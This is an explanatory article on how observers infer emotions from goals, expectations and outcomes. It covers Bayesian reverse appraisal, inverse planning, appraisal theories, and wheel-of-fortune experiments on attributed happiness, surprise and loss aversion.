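# Inferring emotions, and what they reveal about goals and beliefs, with models of appraisal and planning

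## What it means to infer an emotion from goals, expectations and events

People constantly judge what others feel, usually without asking them. Psychologists call such a judgement an emotion attribution. Since about 2010, a small group of psychologists and computer scientists has built mathematical models of how people make these judgements from what the other person wanted, what she expected and what happened to her. Researchers in this field call the person being judged the agent and the person judging the observer.

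Someone who sees a friend run for a bus and miss it can predict that she is annoyed or a little sad, even if he can't see her face. If he later sees a stranger frowning at another bus stop, he may guess that she has just missed her bus, but he will be less sure, because people frown for many reasons. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015) use nearly this example in *Affective cognition* to distinguish forward inference, which goes from causes to effects (here, from the missed bus to the feeling), from backward inference, which goes from effects to causes (here, from the frown to the missed bus).

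Both guesses rest on the same knowledge, that missing a bus tends to make people unhappy, so they should be consistent with each other. An observer who thinks that hardly anyone minds missing a bus should also be slow to explain a frown by a missed bus. If people's judgements in the two directions are consistent in this way, they probably draw on something more organised than a set of separate associations, such as one between missed buses and sad faces.

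### The intuitive theory of emotion

This organised knowledge is called an intuitive theory, or lay theory. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2019), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, define it as a set of concepts, such as goals, personality and behaviour, together with the causal relations between them. Saxe and Houlihan (2017), in *Formalizing emotion concepts within a Bayesian model of theory of mind*, point out that intuitive theories have a causal structure even though people mostly cannot state them or find them by introspection.

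The intuitive theory of emotion covers the causes and effects of emotions. An event's outcome combines with the agent's beliefs and desires to produce an emotion. The emotion then produces expressions (in the face, posture or tone of voice) and deliberate actions, which lead to new outcomes and so to new emotions. An observer cannot see the emotion itself, which statisticians would call a latent variable, and has to infer it from the causes or effects that are visible.

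Ong and colleagues call this reasoning affective cognition. The term implies that people reason about feelings with the same general mechanisms they use to infer from a wet lawn that it has rained, and that only the knowledge they apply is specific to emotion.

That knowledge has to generalize across events, because there are too many to list with a feeling for each. Spilling a coffee, missing a bus and falling off a bicycle seem to have little in common, yet an observer expects similar feelings after all three. Ong and colleagues suggest that the observer reduces each event to the same few features, in this case that the person has unexpectedly lost something, whether coffee, time or health.

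The idea comes from appraisal theory, a family of theories in the psychology of emotion. According to these theories, what a person feels is determined less by an event than by her appraisal of it, which is her evaluation of the event against her goals and expectations. *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the 2014 football World Cup final, in which Mario Götze scored the winning goal for Germany against Argentina. Hundreds of millions of people watched the kick, and their faces differed according to which team they wanted to win and how firmly they believed the ball was going in.

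de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, put the idea compactly. Appraisal is a function that takes an event and a mental state and returns an emotion. An observer who knows the event and can see the emotion may be able to run the function the other way and recover the mental state, which they call reverse appraisal. If the friend watches her bus pull away and looks relieved, the observer learns something that the event alone could not have told him. She probably did not want to get where that bus was going.

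On this account, observers appraise events from the agent's point of view. Which evaluations they use is a separate modelling question, and researchers have answered it in quite different ways. Possible evaluations include whether the agent wanted the outcome, whether the agent expected it, and who caused it.

### Reasoning backwards with Bayes' rule

Forward inference needs only the theory. Backward inference needs something more, because several causes can produce the same frown and the observer has to choose among them. The models handle this with Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory. For an outcome o and an emotion e:

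P(o | e) = P(e | o) × P(o) / P(e)

The vertical bar means "given". P(o) is the prior, how probable the outcome was before the observer noticed any feeling. P(e | o) is the likelihood, how probable the feeling would be if that outcome had occurred, which is the forward inference again. P(o | e) is the posterior, how probable the outcome is now that the observer has taken the feeling into account. P(e) only makes the posteriors add up to one, so modellers often leave it out and write "∝" ("is proportional to") instead of the equals sign.

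We can apply the rule to the stranger at the bus stop using invented figures. To keep things simple, we assume that her low mood is obvious and has only three possible explanations.

| What happened | Prior | Likelihood of low mood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She missed her bus | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.51 |
| She had bad news by phone | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.17 |
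| Nothing; she is waiting | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.32 |

Bad news would best explain her mood, but it is rare, so it ranks last. The missed bus is the most probable explanation because it is both fairly common and fairly upsetting. If the observer had seen a bus leaving as he walked up, he would have started with a higher prior for the missed bus and finished more confident. An example from Ong and colleagues also depends on the prior. An observer finds a hardworking friend in tears. A failed exam would certainly make her cry, but she is no longer taking classes, so the observer rules that out and looks for another explanation.

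The same rule gives reverse appraisal a precise form. Write b for what the agent believed and d for what she desired:

P(b, d | e, o) ∝ P(e | b, d, o) × P(b, d)

For each combination of belief and desire, the observer estimates how probable the feeling would be after this outcome, and weights that estimate by how common the combination is. Relief at missing a bus is very unlikely in someone who wanted to catch it, but quite likely in someone who dreaded the appointment it would take them to. Seeing relief can therefore make dread the more probable explanation, even if it seemed unlikely beforehand. In practice the observer sees only a facial expression, and must also allow for every emotion that could have produced it. This adds a step to the calculation without changing its logic.

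Models of this type are ideal observer models, which work out the best conclusion someone could draw from given evidence and assumptions. Ong and colleagues are explicit that such a model is not a claim about the mental process people use to get there. If people's answers match the model's, that is evidence about what they know and roughly how they weigh it. They could still be reaching those answers by simulation, by habit or by some shortcut that happens to agree with the model.

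### Inverse planning

Besides general knowledge and a person's reaction, an observer can use actions as evidence of wants and beliefs. The friend ran for the bus, so they probably wanted to catch it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this sort of inference into a calculation. They modelled how an agent with a particular goal would plan, then used Bayes' rule to work backwards from an agent's actions to its likely goal, assuming the agent was roughly rational.

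The planning half needs two ideas. The utility of an action, U, is a number for how good the action is from the agent's own point of view, counting both what it achieves and what it costs her. The softmax rule then turns utilities into probabilities of choice:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × U(action, goal))

An agent who follows this rule usually picks the better action, and the parameter β (beta) sets how often. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes to pick the best option almost every time. Suppose that for someone eager to get to work, running has a utility of 2 and strolling a utility of 1, while for someone indifferent, running has a utility of 0 and strolling a utility of 1. With β at 1, the eager person runs 73% of the time and the indifferent person 27%. If an observer thinks she is equally likely to be eager or indifferent and then sees her run, he should put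 the chance that she is eager at 73%. With β at 3 he should put it at 95%, because a single action is stronger evidence of what people want when they act on their wants more reliably.

Baker and colleagues used animated dots, each representing an agent, that moved through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. Each step carried a small penalty until the agent arrived, so a sensible agent took the shortest route. If an agent walks all the way round a wall instead of through a gap in it, it is probably not heading for the goal that the gap leads to.

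Classic inverse planning infers only the mental states that explain actions. The 2009 model infers goals but not beliefs, because it assumes the agent knows the whole maze, and the paper only sketches how to add mistaken beliefs. Baker and others later built models that infer beliefs and desires together, for instance from the path of someone who checks one place, changes course and tries another. None of these models includes emotional reactions. The 2009 paper opens with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and starts running the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished one errand and be off to the next. Her face as she turned might well show which explanation is right, but the model has no variable for it.

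A model of how people choose actions can't fully account for their emotional reactions, for two reasons. First, there is often no action to learn from. The football fans did nothing to bring about the goal, and someone whose bus fails to come has made no choice that an observer could interpret. Second, reactions follow the outcome, so they depend on things that a model of choice leaves out. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, note that surprise, disappointment, regret and relief require comparing what happened with what the agent expected or with what might have happened instead. Guilt, envy and gratitude also depend on what the agent wants for other people and on what she thinks they think of her.

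### What observers attribute and what agents feel

All of these models describe how an observer reasons about an agent's emotions. Whether the observer is right is a separate question, and confusing the two leads readers to misread much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues distinguish appraisal theory, a scientific theory of how emotions arise within a person, from the intuitive theory, which is what ordinary observers assume about that process. Modellers often give the two a similar structure, but one could be wrong where the other is right.

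Ong and colleagues (2019) describe two ways in which an observer's appraisal can differ from the agent's own. The observer may attend to the wrong features of the event, for example by applying the norms of their own culture to someone from another. Or they may attend to the right features but be mistaken about the agent's state of mind. In their example, Sally receives a glowing performance review, and Bob doesn't predict that she will be surprised because he wrongly thinks she had already heard about it. Saxe and Houlihan add errors that observers routinely make. People assume that others share their desires and values, so an observer who hates being late will overestimate how unhappy someone at the bus stop is. People also underestimate how well others cope with and recover from important events.

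What the friend feels, what the observer thinks she feels, and what the model calculates are three different things. Most of the experiments compare the last two. Houlihan and colleagues state that they aim to model people's intuitive theory, not to test it, and they measure only how closely the model's predictions resemble those of human observers. By that standard, if every observer misjudged the friend's mood, a model that made the same mistake would do better than one that calculated her mood correctly.

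A close match between a model's inferences and those of a panel of observers is good evidence about how people reason, but on its own it is no evidence that anyone, human or machine, can tell what the agent feels. Showing that requires comparing the inferences with the agent's own report or some other measure of her state. The same caution applies to inferring goals and beliefs from emotions. If an observer infers from a friend's look of relief that the friend never wanted to go, the inference is sound only if relief arises as he supposes and the look was genuine.

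### Who built the models

Four overlapping groups did much of the research. At Stanford, Ong, Zaki and Goodman modelled how observers of a simple gambling game infer players' feelings from outcomes and outcomes from feelings. At MIT, Wu, Schulz and their co-workers, including Baker and Tenenbaum, added emotional reactions to the older framework of belief, desire and action, and asked when observers can recover a person's beliefs and desires from her reactions. Houlihan, Saxe and others, also at MIT, used inverse planning to infer what contestants on a television game show want and believe, then predicted how observers will expect them to feel. De Melo, Gratch and colleagues at the University of Southern California studied what people infer from the facial expressions of a computer-animated partner in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do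 better if both cooperate than if both defect. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* models an observer in this setting who learns from both the partner's decisions and expressions.

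## Choosing the variables that link events to emotions

A modeller of emotion attribution first has to decide which variables, if any, should link events to emotions. The crudest approach is to use none and simply ask people how a missed bus, a spilled coffee or a lost wallet makes someone feel, then store the answers in a list.

A list matching events to emotions would soon become too long, because emotions depend on the agent as well as the event. If the list covered a thousand kinds of event, and agents could hold any of ten attitudes to each one, from longing to dread, and expect it with any of ten degrees of confidence, it would need 100,000 entries. It still wouldn't cover a new kind of event. People can easily infer emotions about events they have never seen. For example, most people could guess how a couple felt when their wedding cake slid off a ferry.

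Appraisal theories describe every event with the same few features, so the modeller only has to specify which combinations of features lead to which emotions. Four features with three possible values each give only 81 combinations, however many events there are. Roseman, Spindel and Jose (1990) point out in *Appraisals of Emotion-Eliciting Events* that this approach could explain both why very different situations produce the same emotion and why the same situation affects people differently. But a person or program still has to work out the features of each new event.

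### The main appraisal theories

Psychologists developed these features to explain people's own emotions, not observers' guesses about them. Magda Arnold, who gave the word "appraisal" its technical sense in 1960, used three: whether a thing is beneficial or harmful, whether it is present, and how difficult it is to obtain or get rid of. On her account, people get angry at a harm that is present and difficult to overcome, and they fear one that is not yet present but seems too difficult to avoid.

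Ellsworth and Scherer (2003), in *Appraisal Processes in Emotion*, call Richard Lazarus the most influential early appraisal theorist. In 1966 he separated primary appraisal, which concerns what a situation means for a person's well-being, from secondary appraisal, which concerns whether they can cope with it. He also held that people keep reappraising the same event, so their feelings about it change. He later summed up each emotion in a single theme, which for anger is "a demeaning offence against me or mine" (quoted in *Unconscious Emotion and Free-Energy*).

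Ira Roseman's 1979 theory is easier to turn into a program because he set it out as a chart. It combines five appraisals: whether the person is trying to gain something good or avoid something bad, whether that thing is present or absent, how certain the outcome is, what she deserves, and whether circumstances, another person or she caused it. In 1984 he replaced deservingness with power, meaning whether she feels strong or weak in the situation. Roseman and colleagues then asked people to recall times they had felt particular emotions and rate the events that caused those emotions. The ratings supported a role for both power and deservingness.

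Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth also asked people to rate remembered episodes, and looked for the dimensions that best distinguished the emotions. They consistently found five: pleasantness, certainty, whether the person or somebody else controlled events, how much the person wanted to pay attention to the situation, and how much effort the person expected it to take.

Klaus Scherer's list is longer. He proposes that a person checks an event for its novelty, its intrinsic pleasantness, its bearing on her goals, her ability to cope with it and its fit with moral and social standards, in that order, and that her feeling changes with each result. Other theorists doubt that the order is fixed. Most of the checks have several parts. *Human Emotion Experiences Can Be Predicted on Theoretical Grounds* (Scherer and Meuleman, 2013) gives profiles for rage and fear in which both emotions follow a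 sudden event that blocks a goal and contradicts expectations, but the person judges her own power to be high in rage and very low in fear.

Ortony, Clore and Collins wanted a theory of emotion precise enough to program when they wrote *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*, first published in 1988. They suppose that people judge events against their goals, actions against their standards, and objects against their tastes. The current edition distinguishes 24 types of emotion and defines each by the conditions in which it arises. Fear, for example, is a negative feeling about an undesirable event that the person envisages. *AppraisalCloudPCT*, a paper on emotion models for robots, explains that some types, such as gratitude and remorse, combine a judgement of an event's consequences with a judgement of the action that caused it.

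Ellsworth and Scherer find the similarities among appraisal theories more striking than the differences. Nearly all the theories include whether the event was good for the person, and most include how certain it was, who caused it and whether the person can deal with it. The differences still matter when writing a program. In Roseman's 1984 theory, guilt follows events that go against a person's motives, whereas in Scherer's 1988 predictions it follows events that further the person's goals. Both are easy to imagine, since someone could feel guilty after breaking a friend's vase or after winning by cheating.

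### Deriving anger, guilt, relief and disappointment

Four variables recur often enough to serve as a working set. Goal congruence is whether the agent got what she wanted. Expectedness is how likely she thought the outcome was beforehand. Agency is who caused the event and with what intention. Controllability is whether the person responsible could have influenced it.

| What happens | Goal congruence | Expectedness | Agency | Controllability | Likely feeling |
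|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her flatmate hides her keys as a joke, and she misses the bus | Against her goal | Unexpected | Flatmate, on purpose | He could have prevented it | Anger |
| She stays in bed, misses the bus and leaves her son waiting at school | Against her goal | Either | Herself | She could have prevented it | Guilt |
| She is sure she has missed the bus, but it is late and she catches it | For her goal | Unexpected | Circumstances | Out of her hands | Relief |
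| She is sure of catching the bus, but it has broken down | Against her goal | Unexpected | Circumstances | Out of her hands | Disappointment |

Anger and guilt differ here mainly in agency, or who caused the event. Relief and disappointment are opposites, but both require an expectation that did not come true. *Anticipatory and Anticipated Emotions in Regular and Non-regular Exercisers* gives the same analysis in its summary of Ortony and colleagues' theory.

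The same event can lead to different appraisals. *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions* notes that someone who sees a situation as a harm she has escaped may feel relief, while someone who sees it as proof that she predicted correctly may feel gratified. The friend could feel either when the late bus arrives, if she has always said that this bus runs late.

The table simplifies in two ways. First, guilt requires a broken standard, which none of the four variables represents. If the friend had inconvenienced only herself by staying in bed, she would more likely feel regret or annoyance. Second, controllability covers both whether anyone could have prevented the event and whether the agent can do anything about it now. The table uses the first meaning, but Arnold's theory relies on the second. If the flatmate refuses to return the keys and the friend can do nothing about it, Arnold would expect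 dejection instead of anger.

### The causal graph and the inferences it allows

Modellers usually draw the intuitive theory as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the graph by Ong and colleagues, arrows lead from the outcome, beliefs and desires to the emotion, and from the emotion to expressions and actions. Appraisal is the process by which the outcome, beliefs and desires produce the emotion. Houlihan and colleagues draw the appraisals as separate variables, which their model calculates from what the agent wants and believes.

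No arrow leads directly from the outcome to the face, so an observer who already knows that his friend is sad should predict the same expression whether or not he learns that she lost her wallet. Saxe and Houlihan relax this assumption by adding an arrow from goals and values to expressions, arguing that long-term concerns such as relationships and status can shape what a person shows.

Ong and colleagues raise a different worry, that a label such as "angry" may leave out too much. Someone angry about losing will probably behave differently afterwards from someone angry that the rules were unfair, but a model that records only "angry" represents both the same way. Ong and colleagues think choosing a rich enough representation of emotions may be the largest obstacle the field faces.

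They also used the graph to work out which inferences about emotion are possible. They listed all 47 questions an observer could ask that involve the emotion and some of the other variables. Because of the missing arrows, 26 of them reduce to simpler questions. They sorted the remaining 21 into six categories and added counterfactual reasoning as a seventh. In the table, e stands for emotion, o for outcome, b and d for beliefs and desires, x for expression and a for action.

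| Category | Typical form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | P(e given x) or P(e given a) | She is smiling, so she is probably happy |
| Third-person appraisal | P(e given o, b, d) | He has lost his wallet, so he is probably sad |
| Inferring causes | P(o given e) | He is sad, so he may have lost his wallet |
| Cue integration | P(e given o, x) | He has lost his wallet but is smiling, so how does he feel? |
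| Reverse appraisal | P(b, d given e, o) | She looks surprised and happy with a gift, so she wanted it and did not expect it |
| Prediction | P(a given e) | He is angry, so he may scold someone |
| Counterfactual reasoning | P(e given not o) | If he had not lost his wallet, he would not be sad |

Some of these inferences follow the arrows and others go against them, but the same graph and rules of probability cover all seven. When the review came out in 2019, nobody had yet built computational models of how people make the last two kinds of inference about emotions.

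### Hand-coded, rated and computed appraisals

Every version of the graph needs values for the appraisals, and researchers have obtained them in three ways.

Some programmers write the appraisal variables in as rules. The best-known example is EMA, which Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch built for virtual characters. It represents a character's beliefs, desires and plans, and uses rules to derive appraisals from them, such as how desirable an event is and who deserves the blame. Other researchers have added appraisals to multi-agent planners, which are simulations where each agent decides what to do under uncertainty while keeping a model of what the others want and believe. Each agent calculates its own appraisals from its plans and changes in belief, and can estimate another agent's appraisals from its model of that agent.

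Rules need no human raters, and anyone can see why the program reached its answer. But they are only as good as the theory behind them. A programmer who takes the rule for guilt from Roseman will build a different character from one who takes it from Scherer, and neither can tell which rule is right without comparing the results with human judgements. According to Houlihan and colleagues, as of 2023 nobody had made that comparison for the multi-agent planners.

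Human ratings make such rules unnecessary. Researchers ask people how unexpected an event was or who was responsible, and test whether the answers predict the emotion. In the largest such test, Scherer and Meuleman analysed reports from 5,969 website visitors. Each visitor described an event that caused an emotion, picked one or two of 13 emotion labels, and answered 25 questions about how they appraised the event. A program compared the answers with 13 profiles derived from Scherer's theory and returned the emotion with the closest profile. Its first guess matched a label the visitor picked in 51% of cases.

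That figure is easy to misread. Nearly three quarters of visitors picked two labels, and a match with either counted, so guessing at random would have succeeded about 15% of the time. Scherer and Meuleman describe only 7% as complete matches and the other 44% as partial. (Houlihan and colleagues and Saxe and Houlihan both say there were 14 labels, but that was the number in a 1993 predecessor of the program.)

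Of the 2,924 visitors whose labels the program's first guess had missed, 20% said its answer was completely wrong. Scherer and Meuleman also report this as only 10% of all visitors, but the others were not asked. They report that the program identified the right family of emotions (happiness, anger, shame and guilt, or distress) in 59% of cases, against a chance level of one in four. Always answering "distress" would have come fairly close, since 46% of the visitors had described some form of it. For shame and guilt, the program was right in only 23 of 472 cases.

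The study shows that a few appraisals carry information about emotions, even with profiles taken straight from theory. It doesn't show that the appraisals came first, because visitors chose their labels before answering the questions. Someone who had picked "rage" may have remembered more blame than they felt at the time. Scherer and Meuleman think this unlikely, partly because visitors had already written a description of the event, but they concede that the design can't rule it out. The visitors were also judging their own emotions, a limitation that a later study avoids by having observers rate 38 features of short stories.

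The deeper problem with the ratings in both studies is that, to rate how unexpected an outcome was, a person has to understand the story and work out what its protagonist believed, which is most of what a theory of emotion attribution is supposed to explain. A model that relies on ratings also can't handle a new event until someone has rated it.

Houlihan and colleagues therefore compute the appraisals. Their model uses inverse planning to infer what the agent likely wants and believes, then calculates how well the outcome satisfies her wants and how it compares with what she expected and with what might have happened. Its only input is the description given to observers. It can produce different appraisals for two people with the same outcome if their choices or backgrounds suggest that they want different things.

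This approach requires someone to write down a planning model, which is feasible for a game with a few possible moves but much less so for a quarrel between sisters. A mistake about what the agent wants will carry over into every appraisal. Houlihan and colleagues still need human judgements to learn how appraisals map onto emotion words. A calculation built on goals can also miss simple pleasure, which Ellsworth and Scherer treat as separate from goals. In their example, someone's favourite music plays while she is trying to concentrate, so it is pleasant but gets in her way.

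Computing the appraisals seems like the right choice for a model of observers, because an observer has to infer what the agent wants and believes, and this approach makes that inference part of the model. Rules like EMA's start from beliefs and desires that the programmer has given the character, and with ratings, human judges make the inference. Ratings are still useful for finding out which appraisals are worth computing.

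### Whether appraisals come before emotions

Critics of appraisal theory have questioned whether appraisals cause emotions. In the early 1980s the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that feelings often come before thought. He pointed out that people prefer things they have seen before even when they can't remember seeing them. Lazarus replied that appraisals need not be deliberate or conscious. Ortony and colleagues, who recount the dispute, say the field has since moved to models in which quick reactions and slower interpretation shape each other.

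Many appraisal theorists think that appraisals are parts of an emotion, not its causes. On this view, being afraid includes feeling that something bad is happening and that one may not be able to cope with it. Ellsworth and Scherer doubt that experiments can settle the question, because so much depends on what one counts as an emotion. They also describe how emotions affect later appraisals, with angry people more likely to see other people as the cause of new events and happy people more likely to expect good outcomes.

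Much of this dispute doesn't matter for a model of observers. Saxe and Houlihan set aside how concepts shape a person's own emotions and deal only with how people judge the emotions of others. Roseman and colleagues criticise earlier studies in which people guessed how characters in stories would feel, since the answers might reflect the participants' theories of emotion and not emotion itself. Those answers are still useful for modelling observers, which requires data on how people think emotions work.

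The dispute matters in two places. One is the emotion variable in the middle of the graph. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* suggests that people looking at a face first recognise the appraisals behind it, for instance that something unexpected has happened, and only then name the emotion. If so, an observer could infer someone's wants and beliefs from her face without naming her emotion.

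The other is the influence of existing moods on new appraisals, for which the graph by Ong and colleagues has no direct arrow. Suppose a customer snaps at a waiter. An observer who reasons backwards through that graph will tend to conclude that the waiter did something wrong. But if the customer was already angry when he sat down, he may have blamed the waiter for something he would normally have overlooked, so his anger is much weaker evidence about the service.

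## Predicting how someone will feel about the outcome of a gamble

For most events, such as the friend's missed bus, an observer has to guess both what the agent wanted and what she expected. Gambles remove most of this uncertainty. Almost everyone who plays for money wants to win more of it, and if the odds are visible, anyone can calculate what a player should expect. In a game of pure chance, nobody causes the outcome or could have changed it, so the observer can also ignore agency and controllability. The observer then only has to consider how much the player won and how that compares with expectations.

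Ong and colleagues began *Affective cognition* with an experiment using a wheel of fortune. Each of 100 people recruited online watched ten stick-figure characters each spin a wheel. Every wheel had three sectors of different sizes, each with a prize between $0 and $100. After each spin, the observer rated on 9-point scales how happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful, disgusted, content and disappointed the character felt.

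The researchers made 18 wheels and used 50 combinations of a wheel and a result. They chose the sectors so that the prize won and the expected prize were only weakly correlated (0.3), which made it possible to tell which of the two observers were responding to. The program picked results regardless of sector size, so unlikely results came up as often as likely ones. The analysis assumes that observers thought the spins were fair.

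### Seven candidate predictors

A wheel's expected value is the average prize over many fair spins. Suppose a wheel has $25 on 40% of its area, $60 on another 40% and $100 on the remaining 20%. Its expected value is 0.4 × 25 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = $54. The prediction error is the prize a player wins minus this expected value.

The researchers tested seven features of each spin that observers might take into account. The table gives each feature's value when this wheel lands on $60, with the pointer 5% of the sector's width from the $100 sector. The last column shows how many of the eight emotions each feature was a statistically significant predictor of, in regressions that included all seven features.

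| Predictor | Calculation | Value here | Emotions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount won | The prize | 60 | 6 |
| Prediction error | Prize minus expected value | 6 | 7 |
| Absolute prediction error | The same, ignoring the sign | 6 | 7 |
| Regret | Prize minus the best prize on the wheel | −40 | 1 |
| Relief | Prize minus the worst prize on the wheel | 35 | 1 |
| Win probability | Logarithm of the sector's share of the wheel | log 0.4 | 2 |
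| Near miss | Gap between this prize and the neighbouring one, divided by the distance to the boundary | 40 ÷ 0.05 = 800 | 0 |

Ong and colleagues then removed predictors one at a time, wherever the fit did not suffer, and kept those that mattered for most of the emotions. Only the first three qualified. For happiness, the resulting model is:

happiness = c₀ + c₁ × amount won + c₂ × prediction error + c₃ × |prediction error| + noise

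The equations for the other seven emotions differ only in their coefficients. The model is simple enough that *BoxingGym* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that design experiments and look for the model behind the results, includes it as a test environment.

The model shows that observers consider more than the size of a prize when they predict how the winner will feel. They expect someone who wins $60 to be happier if the wheel usually pays less. But the rule for selecting predictors favours those that work across many emotions, and it would discard one that mattered a great deal to a single emotion, such as surprise.

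### Why surprise is different

Observers expect a player to be happier the further a prize is above the expected value, and less happy the further it is below. They expect the player to be more surprised the further the prize is from the expected value, whether above or below. In the three-predictor model, for a prize of a given size, each dollar above expectation adds 0.049 points of surprise and each dollar below adds 0.025.

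Even the absolute prediction error is a poor measure of surprise, because it captures how far the result was from the average, not how unlikely it was. On a wheel that is half $0 and half $100, every spin misses the expected value by $50, but neither result should surprise anyone. Observers in the experiment attributed more surprise when the winning sector was smaller, and this effect remained after the regression controlled for the prediction error. Regret and relief also helped to predict surprise, but not any other emotion.

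Observers rated fear close to the bottom of the scale whatever the outcome, presumably because there is little to be afraid of once the wheel has stopped.

### How many dimensions observers use

The eight emotion ratings may carry overlapping information, since an observer who rates a character as happy will seldom also rate him as sad. Ong and colleagues examined this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of ratings that varies most across judgements, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first combination accounted for 59% of the variance in the ratings, the second for 16%, and each of the others for less than 10%.

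The larger component goes up with happiness and contentment and down with the negative emotions, so the researchers interpret it as valence, or how good or bad the character feels. Its correlation with the prediction error was 0.74. The smaller component goes up with all eight emotions, and they interpret it as arousal, or intensity of feeling. Its correlation with the absolute prediction error was 0.28.

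Interpreting the larger component as valence is convincing, but interpreting the smaller one as arousal is less so. Surprise has a weight of about 0.75 on the smaller component, more than twice that of any other emotion, so that component may mostly measure surprise. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a game played only for money may evoke too narrow a range of feelings to show how many dimensions observers use in other situations.

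If valence follows the prediction error so closely, then a report of feeling good or bad should, on its own, reveal something about what a person expected. In *People Form and Use Inferences Based Purely on Others’ Simple Affective Responses*, Dashti, Hare and Vollberg (2026) found that participants who saw only other people's affective reactions to outcomes inferred from them who had the higher expectations.

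### Gains, losses and loss aversion

Two later experiments tested how observers combine a wheel with a face or a remark, and also included trials with a wheel alone. Ong and colleagues pooled these trials with the first experiment, giving 3,048 observations from 690 people. In the pooled data, happiness rose by 0.0405 points for each dollar won and by 0.036 for each dollar of prediction error, and fell by 0.015 for each dollar of absolute prediction error.

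If a spin lands on $100 instead of $60 and both prizes exceed the expected value, the amount won, the prediction error and the absolute prediction error each rise by 40. Attributed happiness then rises by 40 × (0.0405 + 0.036 − 0.015) = 2.46 points, more than a quarter of the scale.

The equation includes the absolute prediction error so that observers can weigh good and bad surprises differently. When an outcome beats expectations, the absolute error equals the prediction error, and the combined slope is 0.036 − 0.015 = 0.021. When it falls short, the absolute error has the opposite sign, and the combined slope is 0.036 + 0.015 = 0.051. If two characters each win $60, one on a wheel with an expected value of $40 and the other on a wheel with an expected value of $80, beating expectations by $20 adds 0.42 points to the first character's happiness, while falling short by $20 takes 1.02 points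 off the second's.

This asymmetry is called loss aversion. It comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people make risky choices. In this theory, people judge outcomes against a reference point and give losses more weight than equal gains. Characters in the wheel game never lose money, so a "loss" here is a win that is smaller than expected.

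The slope for losses is about 2.4 times the slope for gains. This is close to the ratios found in research on choice, but partly because the equation has a separate term for the amount won. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) cites a canonical estimate of 2.25 and a more recent meta-analysis that puts it at 1.96. The ratio of 2.4 compares characters who win the same prize on different wheels. On a single wheel, an extra dollar also raises the amount won, so it adds 0.0615 points of happiness above expectation and 0.0915 below. The resulting ratio of 1.5 is the better one to compare with the research on choice, because prospect theory has no separate term for the amount won.

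The figure of 2.4 is uncertain for two further reasons. The slope for the absolute prediction error has a 95% confidence interval of −0.025 to −0.005, so if the other slope stays at 0.036, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 5.5. The scale may also create some of the asymmetry. For a $100 prize on the wheel in the table, the equation from the first experiment gives a happiness of 9.2, on a scale that stops at 9. If observers reach the top of the scale, their ratings will respond less to gains than to losses even if they believe happiness responds equally to both. Anger has the same problem at the bottom of the scale. It increases by about 0.05 points for every dollar below expectation and hardly changes above it, but a character who isn't angry to begin with can't become less so.

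Observers could also be wrong about how much losses hurt. Marks and Vollberg describe the evidence for loss aversion in people's feelings as mixed and weaker than in their choices. They also asked language models how gains and losses would feel. When each outcome had its own prompt, eight of nine models gave consistently stronger ratings to gains than to losses. In the two models they tested further, rating many outcomes together removed or reversed most of this difference. This finding is about how language models use words, but it suggests that an asymmetry in ratings can depend on how researchers collect them.

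### What might have happened instead

The prediction error is the difference between an outcome and the average of all the possible outcomes. People also compare an outcome with specific alternatives, or counterfactuals, and research on these comparisons began well before the wheel experiment.

In a 1982 study, Kahneman and Tversky described two travellers, Mr Crane and Mr Tees, who reach the airport half an hour late. Mr Crane learns that his plane left on time, while Mr Tees learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone judged that Mr Tees would be more upset. Both men had expected to miss their planes and both did, so a difference in prediction error can't explain the judgement. It seems to matter that Mr Tees can more easily imagine having caught his plane.

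The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published regret theory in the same year. It holds that people's satisfaction with a choice depends partly on what they would have got from the option they turned down. In 1995 Victoria Medvec, Scott Madey and Thomas Gilovich reported that Olympic bronze medallists looked happier than silver medallists. They proposed that silver medallists compare themselves with the winner, while bronze medallists compare themselves with those who got no medal. This case is harder to interpret than that of the travellers, because a silver medallist may also have expected gold.

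In the first experiment with the wheel game, such comparisons added almost nothing to the prediction error, except for surprise. However, the game is not well suited to testing whether they add anything. Prediction error, regret and relief are the amount won minus the average, the best and the worst prize on the wheel, respectively. Since the average depends on the best, worst and middle prizes, the three measures overlap a good deal and are hard to separate in a regression.

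The pooled data show signs of this problem. With all seven predictors in the model, prediction error was significant only for disappointment. It was significant for five emotions only after the researchers removed redundant predictors. For contentment, this procedure removed prediction error and kept regret and relief, but a model with the original three predictors fit almost as well. So it isn't clear whether observers judge a player's contentment by comparing the prize won with the average prize or with the best and worst prizes.

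Near misses are easier to test, because how close the pointer stops to a boundary doesn't depend on the prizes or the odds. In the pooled data, they affected attributed happiness and no other emotion. Moving the pointer from the middle of the $60 sector to 1% of the sector's width from the $100 boundary lowers attributed happiness by 0.13 points. This is about 5% of what winning the $100 would have added, or about the same as losing $2. At 5% of the sector's width from the boundary, the same equation gives a drop of only 0.02 points.

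Anyone reusing the near-miss term should check its sign. *Near-misses sting even when they are uncontrollable* (Ong, Goodman and Zaki, 2015) calculates the gap for this example as 60 − 100 = −40. With the paper's negative slope, that would make a near miss pleasant. The reported drop in happiness follows only if the gap is positive $40.

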